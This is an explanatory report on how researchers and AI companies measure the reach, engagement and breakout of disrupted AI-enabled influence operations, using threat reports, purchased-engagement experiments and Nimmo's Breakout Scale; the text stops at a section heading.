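# Measuring the real-world impact of disrupted AI-enabled influence operations

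## Threat reports and the different meanings of impact

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties, marketing firms and sometimes individuals run them. The practice is much older than the internet, but most of the cases that investigators now document involve fake social media accounts, invented news sites, or articles under the names of journalists who do not exist. The content itself may well be true. An embassy runs an influence operation if it pays a stranger to sign a slanted editorial, but not if it publishes the same editorial under its own name. An operation also counts as one even if it fails. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* (Murero, 2026) applies the same rule to networks of accounts that feign independence, which it considers manipulative even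 when they fail.

An influence operation is AI-enabled if its operators use generative AI for at least one step. In an invented example, a shipping company wants to stop a rival from building a harbour on a small island, so it hires a marketing firm to turn the islanders against the plan. The firm buys sixty social media accounts, gives them the names and faces of fishermen and schoolteachers, and sets up a website that looks like a local newspaper. The two employees running the campaign don't speak the island's language, so they ask a chatbot for a calendar of themes, forty articles, two hundred comments in the local idiom and a weekly report telling the client how well the campaign is going. The employees still choose the target and publish each post themselves.

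Real operators use AI at all of these points and at some more mundane ones. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to draft employment contracts for a radio station's staff and scoring rubrics that helped decide whom to fire.

### What a threat report contains

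The public knows about such cases largely through threat reports, in which a company describes misuse that it found and acted against. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the most consistent layout. Each case in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has the same four headings. "Actor" covers whom the company banned and where they probably worked. "Behavior" covers how they used their accounts and where the material went. "Completions", the industry's word for a model's outputs, covers what they asked the model to write. "Impact" is a judgement of how far the operation got, usually with a rating on the Breakout Scale, a six-step ranking of how far an operation's content spread.

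One case from that report, which OpenAI nicknamed "Trolling Stone", illustrates this layout. ChatGPT users, very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay among other places, generated articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish defending Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom the Argentinian authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. The material appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, and some of the comments appeared under *Rolling Stone* Argentina's posts about music, because the magazine had written unkindly about Rudnev. On impact, OpenAI noted that the Pages typically had a few hundred followers and single-digit engagement per post, and that regional news sites had apparently published some of the articles. Anthropic's cases follow a similar plan and add a passage on how Anthropic disrupted the operation, typically by banning the accounts, building new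 detection methods, and passing web domains and account names to other companies.

OpenAI began its series in early 2024 with a report on state-affiliated groups, and that May it published its first on influence operations. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) lists two operations from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, none rated above 2 on the scale. Several reports a year followed, usually with low ratings. The ratings in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, were unusually high, with a 5 for a Russian operation and a 4 for an Iranian one, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

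Other companies also publish threat reports. Anthropic released them in March, August and November 2025, and its September 2026 edition includes nine influence cases alongside cyberattacks, fraud and other misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other firms' tools. Meta has reported on deceptive networks on its own platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. Research firms with no platform or model of their own publish reports as well. In *Cheap Tricks*, one of these firms, Graphika, judged from engagement figures that the AI-enabled operations on record had a limited ability to reach real audiences, which is much the same verdict the AI companies reached.

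### What "impact" can refer to

In the phrase "limited impact", the word "impact" can refer to at least seven things, which form a rough chain from the operator's work to a change in the world. The table follows the harbour campaign along this chain.

| Link | What it means | In the harbour example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the operators produce | Forty articles and two hundred comments |
| Reach | How many people could have seen the content, or did see it | 9,000 views |
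| Engagement | Visible reactions, such as likes, replies and shares | 120 likes, 80 of them from the firm's own accounts |
| Breakout | Spread into new communities, platforms or media | A real newspaper quotes one of the fake fishermen |
| Change in belief | People think something they would not otherwise have thought | Some islanders now expect the harbour to ruin the fishing |
| Change in behaviour | People do something they would not otherwise have done | Some of them sign a petition |
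| Political result | A decision or an election turns out differently | The island council cancels the harbour |

Evidence for one link does not establish the next, and the documented cases show gaps all the way along.

Output is the easiest link to count but the least informative about the others. Anthropic traced one network of about seventy fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages, but most of what the investigators found drew little observable engagement. In a Russia-linked case, OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. It attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

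View counts may also include views that do not come from people. An operator used Claude to build a platform, sold by a Turkish technology company, for manipulating Malaysian politics through roughly a thousand fake accounts on X. Anthropic saw a request on the platform for one million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Impact depends on the authentic audience, the real people who are not part of the operation, and a raw total does not separate them out.

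The middle stages of the chain do not occur in a fixed order. The Iranian operators described in OpenAI's October 2026 report invented at least seven journalists and placed almost a hundred articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. According to CyberScoop, those stories often drew few comments or social media reactions, so the operation had breakout without much engagement. An analyst who treated the number of likes as an upper limit on the later stages would have missed the placements.

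Breakout, in turn, is weak evidence that people believed a story. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the Russian operation in the same report released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government's denial is good evidence that the story had reached officials and worried them, but it doesn't show how many residents believed the recording. Some may have heard of it only because the government denied it.

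Measuring effects on behaviour is difficult in a different way from measuring effects on belief, because researchers can often count what people did but not what caused them to do it. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a natural disaster. Officials can count who evacuated and who stayed, but people stay for many reasons, such as not receiving the order, not understanding it, or not being able to afford to leave. To attribute one person's decision to one piece of false information, researchers would have to rule out all of these. The caution comes partly from a practitioner, as Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale and writes these assessments as a threat investigator at OpenAI. The same team reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to public information. Only nine claimed to measure any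 impact, and all nine relied on one-off experiments with narrow topics.

Wanless (2020) made the general point in *On Disinformation*, before generative AI was widely used: "Evidence of activity is not the same as proof of effect." To show an effect, an analyst needs a baseline, a reason to connect the operation to a specific change, and a way to track that change in the audience.

### Three comparisons

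A baseline of this kind estimates the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the operation and which nobody can observe. The operation's effect is the difference between the counterfactual and what did happen. Suppose that support for the harbour fell from 55 per cent before the campaign to 49 per cent after it. In the same months, an engineer announced that the harbour would cost twice as much as planned, and that news alone would have lowered support to 49.5 per cent. The operation then accounts for half a point, although the firm will tell its client that it moved support by six.

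Which thing to remove depends on the question. Three comparisons matter for AI-enabled operations:

- The world without the operation. This gives the effect of the operation as a whole.
- The operation without AI. This gives the uplift, which is what the operators gained by using AI compared with the same operation without it.
- The operation without the disruption. This gives the effect of the bans, the sharing of evidence and the publicity.

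The answers can differ widely. Suppose the chatbot's developer banned the firm in the fifth week, and someone could rerun the year with one change at a time. With human translators in place of the chatbot, support ends at 49.2 instead of 49, so AI was responsible for 0.2 of the half point. With no ban, the fake newspaper finds a following and support ends at 46, so the ban prevented a three-point drop, six times the operation's actual effect. In another version of the island, the fake newspaper never finds a following and support ends at 49 with or without the ban, so the ban had no effect. In both versions, the developer's investigators would see the same sixty accounts, some articles and a handful of likes.

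Using a chatbot leaves records with its developer that can get an operation caught, which complicates the comparison with an operation that doesn't use AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" whose website carried dozens of articles under the wrong names. OpenAI's investigators started from AI-generated social media posts that promoted the site, and those posts led them to the rest of the operation. If the operators had written the posts themselves, OpenAI would have had no prompts to investigate. Any estimate of uplift therefore depends on whether one assumes the ban would still have happened without AI.

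This is why "we saw little engagement", the most common finding in threat reports, does not by itself answer any of the three questions. The finding is still useful, because a post that nobody saw cannot directly persuade anybody, and an operation with a real audience of a few hundred people did not swing a national election through its posts. But few likes do not mean few readers, since most people who read a post leave no mark on it, and investigators can only count reactions to the posts they found. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) allows for both limits when it reports that most of the posts "we identified" from two China-origin campaigns had drawn little or no "observable" engagement.

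Low engagement makes a large effect on mass opinion less likely, but it does not show what would have happened without the operation. It is weak evidence about the impact of operations that never sought a large audience. One of those China-origin campaigns also tried to generate insults for the X account of a single Chinese dissident, a kind of harassment that can work without likes.

Low engagement gives almost no information about uplift. Few people read the French agency's 8,913 articles, but without AI the agency might have published three hundred, or never started. AI could have saved it a lot of labour without increasing its audience.

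Low engagement could mean that a disruption prevented little or that it came early enough to work. Anthropic offers both explanations, reporting that most of the content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement and that in several cases it stepped in before the operation could build an audience. An operation that was going nowhere and one that was caught early look alike on the day of the ban. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how similar operations fared when nobody stopped them.

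### Who can see what

Each party that reports on influence operations sees a different part of them. An AI company sees prompts and outputs, sometimes weeks before anything appears in public. It also sees the operators' internal administration. In the Russian case of October 2026, the operators used ChatGPT for internal reports on wage scales and on whom to hire and fire. OpenAI inferred from these reports that the group probably ran the Latin American think tank at the centre of the operation, rather than merely working for it. But Anthropic says that its view of an operation ends once the operation goes live. Its investigators counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories from one operator in Bangladesh, and saw matching videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. They could not identify the channels that had published the full output.

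An AI company's view of an operation is partial even at the drafting stage. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operators who wrote video prompts in ChatGPT, apparently for use with other firms' models. In the Burke Institute case, none of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models.

A platform can see accounts, posts, views and followers. In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta both reported on Stoic, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv. OpenAI could describe the articles and comments that Stoic had generated, while Meta could count the accounts and followers on its own services. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and one group. It found that about 2,000 accounts followed the Instagram profiles, about 500 followed the pages, and fewer than 100 had joined the group. An AI company could not get those figures from its own records, and Meta had no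 such figures for Stoic's posts on X.

Journalists and independent researchers work from public evidence. After OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute, reporters at Fortune (2026) used an internet archive to find that the site had existed since February 2025 but had published nothing before that October. They also contacted one of its listed authors, who had not known that the site was using her name. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that the site was still online and publishing after the ban, which OpenAI's own records could not have shown. These outside investigators are independent of the companies, but they cannot see private viewing data, and a platform's takedown often deletes the posts they would want to study.

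The parties sometimes supply information that others lack. A lead from Meta started OpenAI's investigation of a Russian operator who was planting articles in African news sites, and a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the operator in the Central African Republic. Pooling their information would give a fuller account of output, reach, engagement and breakout, but it would still not include what any reader believed before and after seeing a post.

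## Reach and engagement

Threat reports usually assess impact using public counts of views, followers, likes and shares. Investigators use these numbers largely because they are easy to get. Collecting them doesn't require a survey or a platform's help, and they start accumulating as soon as an operator posts.

### What the counts record

An impression is one display of a post on one screen. A view of a text post is usually the same thing, but for a video, platforms may also require a minimum playing time, which each company sets for itself. Both measures can count the same person more than once. If someone scrolls past the same post on three mornings, the post gains three views but at most one reader. Platforms can estimate how many different people the views came from, but they rarely share that estimate with outsiders.

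An account's follower count gives a rough idea of how many people might see its next post, although many followers won't see it and recommendation systems may show it to people who don't follow the account. A like is better evidence of attention than a view because someone had to press a button, but people also like posts out of politeness. A share is both a reaction and a source of additional reach, since it passes the post on to new readers. It does not show agreement, because people also share posts to mock them.

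Views and likes can be very far apart. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested platform defences for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. They bought fake advertising accounts and used them to promote AI-generated posts on five platforms. For €130 they got 206,234 views and 200 likes, or roughly one like per thousand views. An investigator who could see only the likes might well conclude that the posts had reached hardly anybody. Advertising is an extreme case, because the platform shows the post to people who did not ask for it, but influence operators consider it too. The team behind one of the China-origin campaigns of 2026 planned to combine ordinary Facebook posts with Facebook ads, according to a work report it had uploaded to ChatGPT.

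### From a prompt to a public post

An AI company knows what its model wrote but not where the text went, so it has to match its own records to public posts to find their view counts. OpenAI did this for a network linked to Rybar, a Russian brand whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The investigators began with a set of ChatGPT accounts and read their prompts and the model's responses. One user had requested seven tweets. The investigators searched for the same wording in public and found six of the seven on X, each posted by a different account. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

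The top tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the bottom one, but less than four times as many per hundred followers (about 25, compared with 7). This mostly supports OpenAI's view that the popularity of the accounts explains the difference in views.

None of the accounts declared any connection to Rybar, and OpenAI could not confirm how the text got from ChatGPT to them. This makes it hard to interpret the views on the account with 600,000 followers. They were the operation's own reach if the operators controlled the account, but a sign of breakout if a sympathetic commentator had received the text and posted it.

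Nobody outside the operation knows what became of the seventh tweet either. The operators may have discarded it, reworded it so much that a search no longer found it, or posted it from an account that X later removed. Even light editing makes it harder to find a text by searching for its exact wording. In the Argentinian campaign for Konstantin Rudnev, someone removed the em dashes from at least one article before publication, apparently to hide that a chatbot had written it. A news website in Ghana ran another operation's article with the dashes removed and the sentences garbled. A person comparing the original and published versions would still recognise them, but a thorough rewrite, or a translation with another company's tool, would be much harder to trace.

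Deleted accounts cause a different kind of undercount. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it, so the investigators had no generated posts to look for. Instead, they searched for a hashtag from a status report that the user later asked ChatGPT to polish. They found it in small quantities on X, the art site Pixiv, Blogspot and YouTube. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. But according to the user, platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, and OpenAI acknowledged that its evidence was probably incomplete.

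Accounts that last only a few days rarely gather a large audience, so those missing from the data may not have added much to the campaign's reach. But the remaining accounts are not a random sample, and if platforms remove active accounts sooner than quiet ones, their posts will look less successful than the campaign as a whole.

Closed spaces are the largest gap in reach data. Only members can see posts in a private Facebook group, WhatsApp messages have no public counter, and a post's metrics don't include screenshots forwarded to a family chat. Telegram is partly open, since its public channels display subscriber numbers. OpenAI's report on the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community promoted from Russia, found that typical social media posts drew few views and the official accounts had few subscribers, but that the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000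 to 20,000 followers each. One operator had asked ChatGPT for logos for a dozen channels, which gave investigators a lead to an audience they could otherwise have missed.

A match rate would help readers judge how much an impact statement leaves out. Matching six of seven outputs would be reassuring, but matching sixty of six thousand would mean that the investigators had measured engagement with only a small and possibly unusual part of the campaign.

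### Counts that come out too high

Other errors make an operation look more popular than it was. The simplest is to count reactions from the operation's own accounts. Spamouflage, a pro-China spam network, had hundreds of accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter when *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) described it, but all the reactions to its posts came from other members of the network. Generative AI makes such reactions easier to produce, since the same chatbot can write both the post and the replies. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that the operators of a Chinese operation, which OpenAI called "Sneer Review", often generated a post together with the comments under it. In the Rudnev campaign, too, most of the comments answered articles that the operation itself had produced.

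To remove these reactions from the total, an investigator has to look at who reacted. OpenAI did so for one post in 2026 that had been quoted by accounts from two suspected China-origin clusters. Every account that quoted it appeared to be fake. All of them were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted very little. Checking accounts this way is feasible for a few dozen, much harder for thousands of likes, and impossible for views, which have no names attached.

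Operators can also buy engagement from strangers. In 2019, NATO StratCom COE in Riga tested how easy this is by spending €300 on 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers. Four weeks later, about four in five of these were still online.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 126 non-political posts on seven platforms. For what they reported as €252, sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from about 30,000 fake accounts. After four weeks, 43 per cent of the fake engagement remained on X, 56 per cent on YouTube, 79 per cent on Facebook, 84 per cent on Instagram and all of it on Bluesky. That is an improvement on most earlier rounds, but an investigator opening one of these posts a month later would still have found mostly fake reactions on nearly every platform.

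Removing fake accounts can leave misleading engagement counts behind. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96 per cent of the fake accounts that researchers had identified, but left up their likes and comments, so anyone checking a post would see the total but could no longer inspect the accounts that produced it. TikTok removed fake engagement only from the sample of posts that the researchers sent it.

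Views were cheapest on X, where €10 bought 156,000. About the same amount could have bought the 150,000 views on the most-seen Rybar tweet. Nothing suggests that the operators bought views, and 600,000 followers are enough to explain the tweet's reach. But nobody could rule it out from the view count alone.

The timing of likes sometimes reveals that they were bought. For *Paying for Likes* (2014), researchers set up Facebook pages as bait, bought likes for them and studied the accounts that responded. Some sellers used obvious bots, which delivered likes in bursts and had few connections to one another. Others delivered likes gradually from real or well-disguised users with ordinary-looking networks of friends, and these likes are much harder to tell from genuine interest.

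Analysts who exclude fake engagement from their counts should still include the real readers it brought to a post. Ranking algorithms treat popularity as a sign of quality and show popular posts to more people, which, as *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) explains, is one of the main reasons for faking popularity. A thousand bought likes may lead the platform to show the post to real readers who would not otherwise have seen it.

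An operation's follower counts can include people who followed a page before the operation acquired it. One of the Facebook Pages that a Russian operator used to influence African audiences was called "Kenya Watchtower". Its public history showed that it was originally called "Farmtown5", and OpenAI inferred that the operation had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. People who followed the Page under its old name had not chosen to follow a page about Kenyan politics.

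Threat reports usually conclude that an operation got little engagement, and undercounts matter much more for that conclusion than inflated counts do. If a post has five likes and three are fake, its real engagement is even lower. Fake reactions are a serious problem when someone cites large numbers as proof of success. Unmatched posts, deleted accounts and closed groups are better reasons to doubt that an operation had limited reach, because they can lead to undercounts.

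### The 126 million

The best-known reach figure for an influence operation predates generative AI. The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online. Nimmo cites press reports that up to 126 million Americans might have come across its Facebook posts between the start of 2015 and August 2017. That would be a large share of the adult population. The figure estimates how many people might have seen the posts, though it is easily mistaken for the number Russia influenced.

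Nimmo gives several reasons why the Facebook figure cannot serve that purpose. It covers one platform, while the agency also worked on Twitter, Instagram, YouTube and various websites. Adding the other platforms would not fix this, because totals without context are also misleading. The agency posted over 9 million tweets between 2014 and 2017, but more of them were in Russian than in English, so the total is a poor measure of its campaign in America. The Facebook figure also does not account for amplification by fake accounts, the size of the groups the agency targeted, or how often each person saw its posts. Nor does it show whether people who don't use social media came across the same messages elsewhere.

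Leaving out Instagram makes the operation look smaller, while fake amplification makes it look bigger. The most serious fault is probably the missing number of exposures per person, because someone who scrolled past one post in 32 months counts the same as someone who read the agency's Pages every day. The total could describe a campaign in which nearly everybody saw a single post or one in which millions of people saw hundreds, and any estimate of persuasion would differ greatly between the two. Nimmo concludes that the figure confirms that the agency was running a big operation but does not measure its impact.

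### What a count needs for comparison

Even a perfect count needs a baseline. The fake newspaper's 9,000 views might be a lot on an island where the real newspaper usually gets 2,000, but not where it gets 90,000. Analysts sometimes compare an operation with genuine news outlets, but Nimmo warns that they may pick an unsuitable outlet and so make "their" operation look more important than it was.

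It would be useful to compare the Rybar tweets' views with those of the same accounts' other tweets. If the account with 600,000 followers gets 150,000 views for almost anything it posts, then the AI-generated tweet reached no more people than whatever the account would have posted instead. If the account normally gets 20,000, then 150,000 views would mean something about this tweet worked unusually well.

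To show that AI has changed the reach of influence operations, researchers need a baseline from before AI, and Lai and colleagues explain why none exists. Authorities recorded losses from online fraud long before generative AI existed, so researchers can check whether reported losses have grown since. The record of influence operations consists mostly of case studies that investigators wrote one at a time, without a common method. To build a baseline, researchers would have to review those cases systematically and then follow new operations over many years. They add that the relation between how much content an operation produces and how many people it reaches is complex and nonlinear, so a count of articles cannot substitute for the missing audience data.

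Some questions need two baselines. Lai and colleagues discuss the worry that AI will flood science with fabricated papers and erode trust in knowledge. To test this, researchers would need both the historical rate of rejected and retracted papers and a series of polls on how much people trust science. With only the retractions, they would know that the literature had got worse but not whether trust had fallen. Similarly, growth in an influence operation's audience would show that it reached more people, but not whether it changed their views.

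Researchers also need a reliable way to tell which content AI produced, which was essential in six of the seven scenarios considered at the paper's workshop. An AI company can do without one for text from its own model, because it has the original, but not for content from other companies' models or from models that operators run on their own machines. The anti-Takaichi posts show that such content can be all that investigators find.

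Platform enforcement also changes from year to year. In the NATO centre's tests, platforms removed an average of 13 per cent of the fake accounts in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. If influence operations reached fewer people in 2025 than in 2024, better enforcement could explain the drop even if the operators' behaviour and the usefulness of AI to them had not changed.

### What outside researchers can obtain

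Independent researchers could build such baselines if they had the data, but platforms have made it harder to get. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, traces the change to two decisions. In 2023 Twitter, now X, withdrew the free interface that academics used to collect posts in bulk, and researchers who could not pay lost that access. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, which had let researchers see how a Page's posts usually performed. Outsiders can still record the likes on a single post, but collecting them for ten thousand posts or reconstructing last year's figures is much harder.

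The main legal remedy is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 25 services so far. It gives researchers two ways to get data. Under Article 40(12), they can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Universities and non-profit organisations can both use this route, according to *Researchers' access to data*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM. Article 40(4) covers data that is not public, which could include figures on who saw a post, but only "vetted" researchers can request it. The European Commission (2025) requires them to belong to a research institution, to study the systemic risks listed in the Act or the measures against them, and to publish their results free of charge. A national regulator checks each application and passes it on to the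 platform.

The second route opened on 28 October 2025 and has been slow. One team applied that day for TikTok data. The team's account, DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), reports that the Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, and that the application had failed on five of seven conditions. For instance, the team had not proved its vetted status or sufficiently shown that it could keep the data secure. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience does little to explain the failure. A Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and that no researchers had yet obtained any data, but that the process was improving.

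Even a smooth procedure would have limits for studying influence operations. Four months is a long time when platforms delete an operation's accounts within days, although a request might still recover records the public can no longer see. The research must also concern risks within the EU, but many of the AI-enabled operations on record targeted people outside Europe. A team that wanted to know how many Kenyans saw "Kenya Watchtower", or how many Argentinians read the Rudnev articles, would struggle to justify its request.

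Outsiders can also read what the platforms publish. The Act requires the largest services to release a yearly risk assessment and an independent audit. Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe a searchable library of these documents in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, and call the documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Voluntary reporting is uneven. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that TikTok published detailed accounts of covert influence operations during their study, X released no enforcement update, and Meta gave the number of fake accounts it had removed from Facebook but not from Instagram.

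In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It used that category because the Act has none for AI services, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vetted researchers could now in principle ask OpenAI for data too, including how many of an operation's outputs its investigators had failed to find online, but whether ChatGPT's designation as a search engine covers such records is unclear.

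## Breakout and the six-category scale

Researchers outside the platforms usually cannot find out how many people saw an operation's posts, but they can often find out where the posts went. Breakout is the spread of a post to people whom the operators could not reach themselves, as when a real teacher copies it into a parents' group and a newspaper then prints it. Reposts by the operation's own accounts do not count. The Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in 2020, ranks operations by how far their posts spread in this way.

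### Why the scale tracks spread

Nimmo designed the scale for journalists, open-source researchers, platform staff and others who investigate operations that are still running. He argues that they cannot in practice measure a change in opinion. They would have to poll the target audience before, during and after the campaign, but they usually discover a campaign well after it has begun. Comments under a post show only the views of people who chose to comment. Campaigns also tend to address large subjects, such as the war in Syria or an American election, where many other things influence opinion at the same time.

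Investigators also rarely know what the operators wanted, and Nimmo illustrates this with a mistake of his own. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company, secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas. One was against an Islamic cultural centre and the other was a counter-protest. The invitation to the first reportedly encouraged people to bring their guns. When the story came out in 2017, Nimmo and other analysts assumed that the operation had succeeded because it had brought two hostile groups together from about 5,500 miles away. He later doubted this, since fewer than a dozen people had turned up for the anti-Muslim protest and about 60 for the other, and nobody was hurt. The operation failed if the agency wanted a riot, but it succeeded if the agency only wanted to see whether Americans would turn up.

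The scale therefore tracks something investigators can observe. Content must reach a community before it can change opinions there, and analysts can often trace how it arrived. Nimmo compares an operation's story to a virus, which is most dangerous when it can jump between hosts.

The analyst first looks for the "insertion point", the place where the operators planted the content. This may be a Facebook group, a movement active on several platforms, or a single journalist who receives an email. The analyst then looks for "breakout moments", when the content spreads organically to people it had not reached before. If the operators post the same article on a second platform themselves, that counts as a second insertion point rather than a breakout.

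One operation can have several breakout moments. In 2016, Russian military intelligence stole thousands of emails from the U.S. Democratic National Committee. It invented a hacker persona to release them, gained followers under that name, and pitched the material to journalists. WikiLeaks then offered to host future leaks. After the emails came out, the committee's chairwoman and other senior staff resigned. At each step, the material reached a larger or more influential audience.

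Operations can also shrink, so a category describes an operation at one moment. According to Nimmo, the Internet Research Agency was active on several platforms with little organic breakout in September 2014, affected policy in late 2016, and was confined to a single platform with limited breakout in October 2019.

### The six categories

| Category | Rule | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
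| One | One platform, no breakout | A Twitter campaign against Polish protesters in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within a couple of hours |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | The Internet Research Agency's 2019 campaign drew some reactions from real users but stayed on Instagram |
| Three | Breakout on several platforms, but not into mainstream media | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the press reported on it |
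| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations from a fake website run by an Iranian operation |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats the message | Donald Trump repeated a claim, promoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignations that followed the release of the stolen Democratic emails |

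Operations rarely end in Category Three, because a story that spreads by itself on several platforms tends to attract reporters who cover social media, and their articles move the operation to Category Four. Nimmo therefore considers Category Three the last good opportunity to expose an operation before its story reaches traditional media.

Hostile coverage counts towards Category Four. After a terrorist attack in London in March 2017, some of Britain's biggest tabloids featured an anti-Muslim tweet from one of the Internet Research Agency's accounts. Much of the coverage was critical, but it introduced the account to a broad new audience. Nimmo accepts that exposure can also slow a story down, but he doesn't offer a way to predict which will happen.

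An operation can reach Category Five without having invented the story that the celebrity repeats. The claim about Google had been circulating, and fact-checkers had debunked it, months before Trump repeated it in a September 2016 speech. Sputnik ran a long article about it, which Breitbart cited as its source, and Trump probably got the story from Breitbart. Nimmo also uses "celebrity" broadly, and another of his examples is the musician Roger Waters, who repeated a false claim that a Syrian rescue group was fake.

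Nimmo writes that the scale approximates an operation's "potential impact in close to real time". If a politician repeated an operation's message in a debate and everyone else rejected it, the operation would have a high category but perhaps no effect. An operation might also have an effect that its operators did not want.

The scale tracks breakout, which is not quite the same as impact or reach. An operation can reach a million people without breaking out, or break out to a newspaper that hardly anyone reads. The paper's subtitle, "Measuring the impact of influence operations", overstates what the scale measures. Dark Reading also said that it measures impact, and the Council on Foreign Relations described it as a way to characterise reach.

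### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI has used the scale since its first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, in May 2024. The table lists some of the company's ratings from then until October 2026.

| Report | Operation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel | None above Two |
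| October 2024 | Stop News: a Russian network of fake news outlets | Three |
| October 2025 | Stop News again | Two, replacing the earlier Three |
| February 2026 | Fish Food: posts for the Russian brand Rybar and other accounts | Top end of Three |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone: the Argentinian campaign for Konstantin Rudnev | Low end of Four |
| February 2026 | No Bell: Russian articles planted in African news sites | Low end of Four |
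| June 2026 | Two China-origin campaigns on American technology policy | One |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute: a supposed expert community promoted from Russia | Low end of Three |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark: a Russian front organisation in Latin America | Five |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines: Iranian articles under invented journalists' names | Four for the articles, Two for social media comments |

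The Five was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Ratings were higher in 2026 than in 2024, but this doesn't show that influence operations in general have become better at spreading, because the table covers only operations that used ChatGPT and that OpenAI caught and chose to write about. Some of OpenAI's investigations also start with tips from other companies, as No Bell did.

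Bot Mutiny also reports that, among the 30 covert influence operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that get their content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts.

No Bell illustrates the pattern. According to OpenAI, one of its Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newly created Pages had almost none. The operator had more success with a persona called "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name OpenAI's investigators found on 53 articles, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*. Godsin supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but the investigators found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research archive, and his photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's networking profile.

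An obvious explanation is that a newspaper already has readers who trust it, while a new fake account has to build an audience. In 2024, KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reported a similar view from Nimmo, that AI helps operators produce and translate more content but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution.

However, the pattern is partly true by definition. An operation reaches Category Four on the Breakout Scale by placing content in real media. If "further" means a higher category, operations that get into the media must rank above those that stay on social media, whatever happens to their audiences.

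The claim could be false if "further" means more readers, and the published evidence for it is thin. OpenAI gave no readership figures for the Godsin articles. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read any article. The Rybar tweet with over 150,000 views came from an operation that OpenAI rated Category Three, and it may well have had more readers than all the Godsin articles combined. The pattern is a sensible guide to which operations deserve attention first, but OpenAI has not shown that media placements reach more people.

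### Stop News

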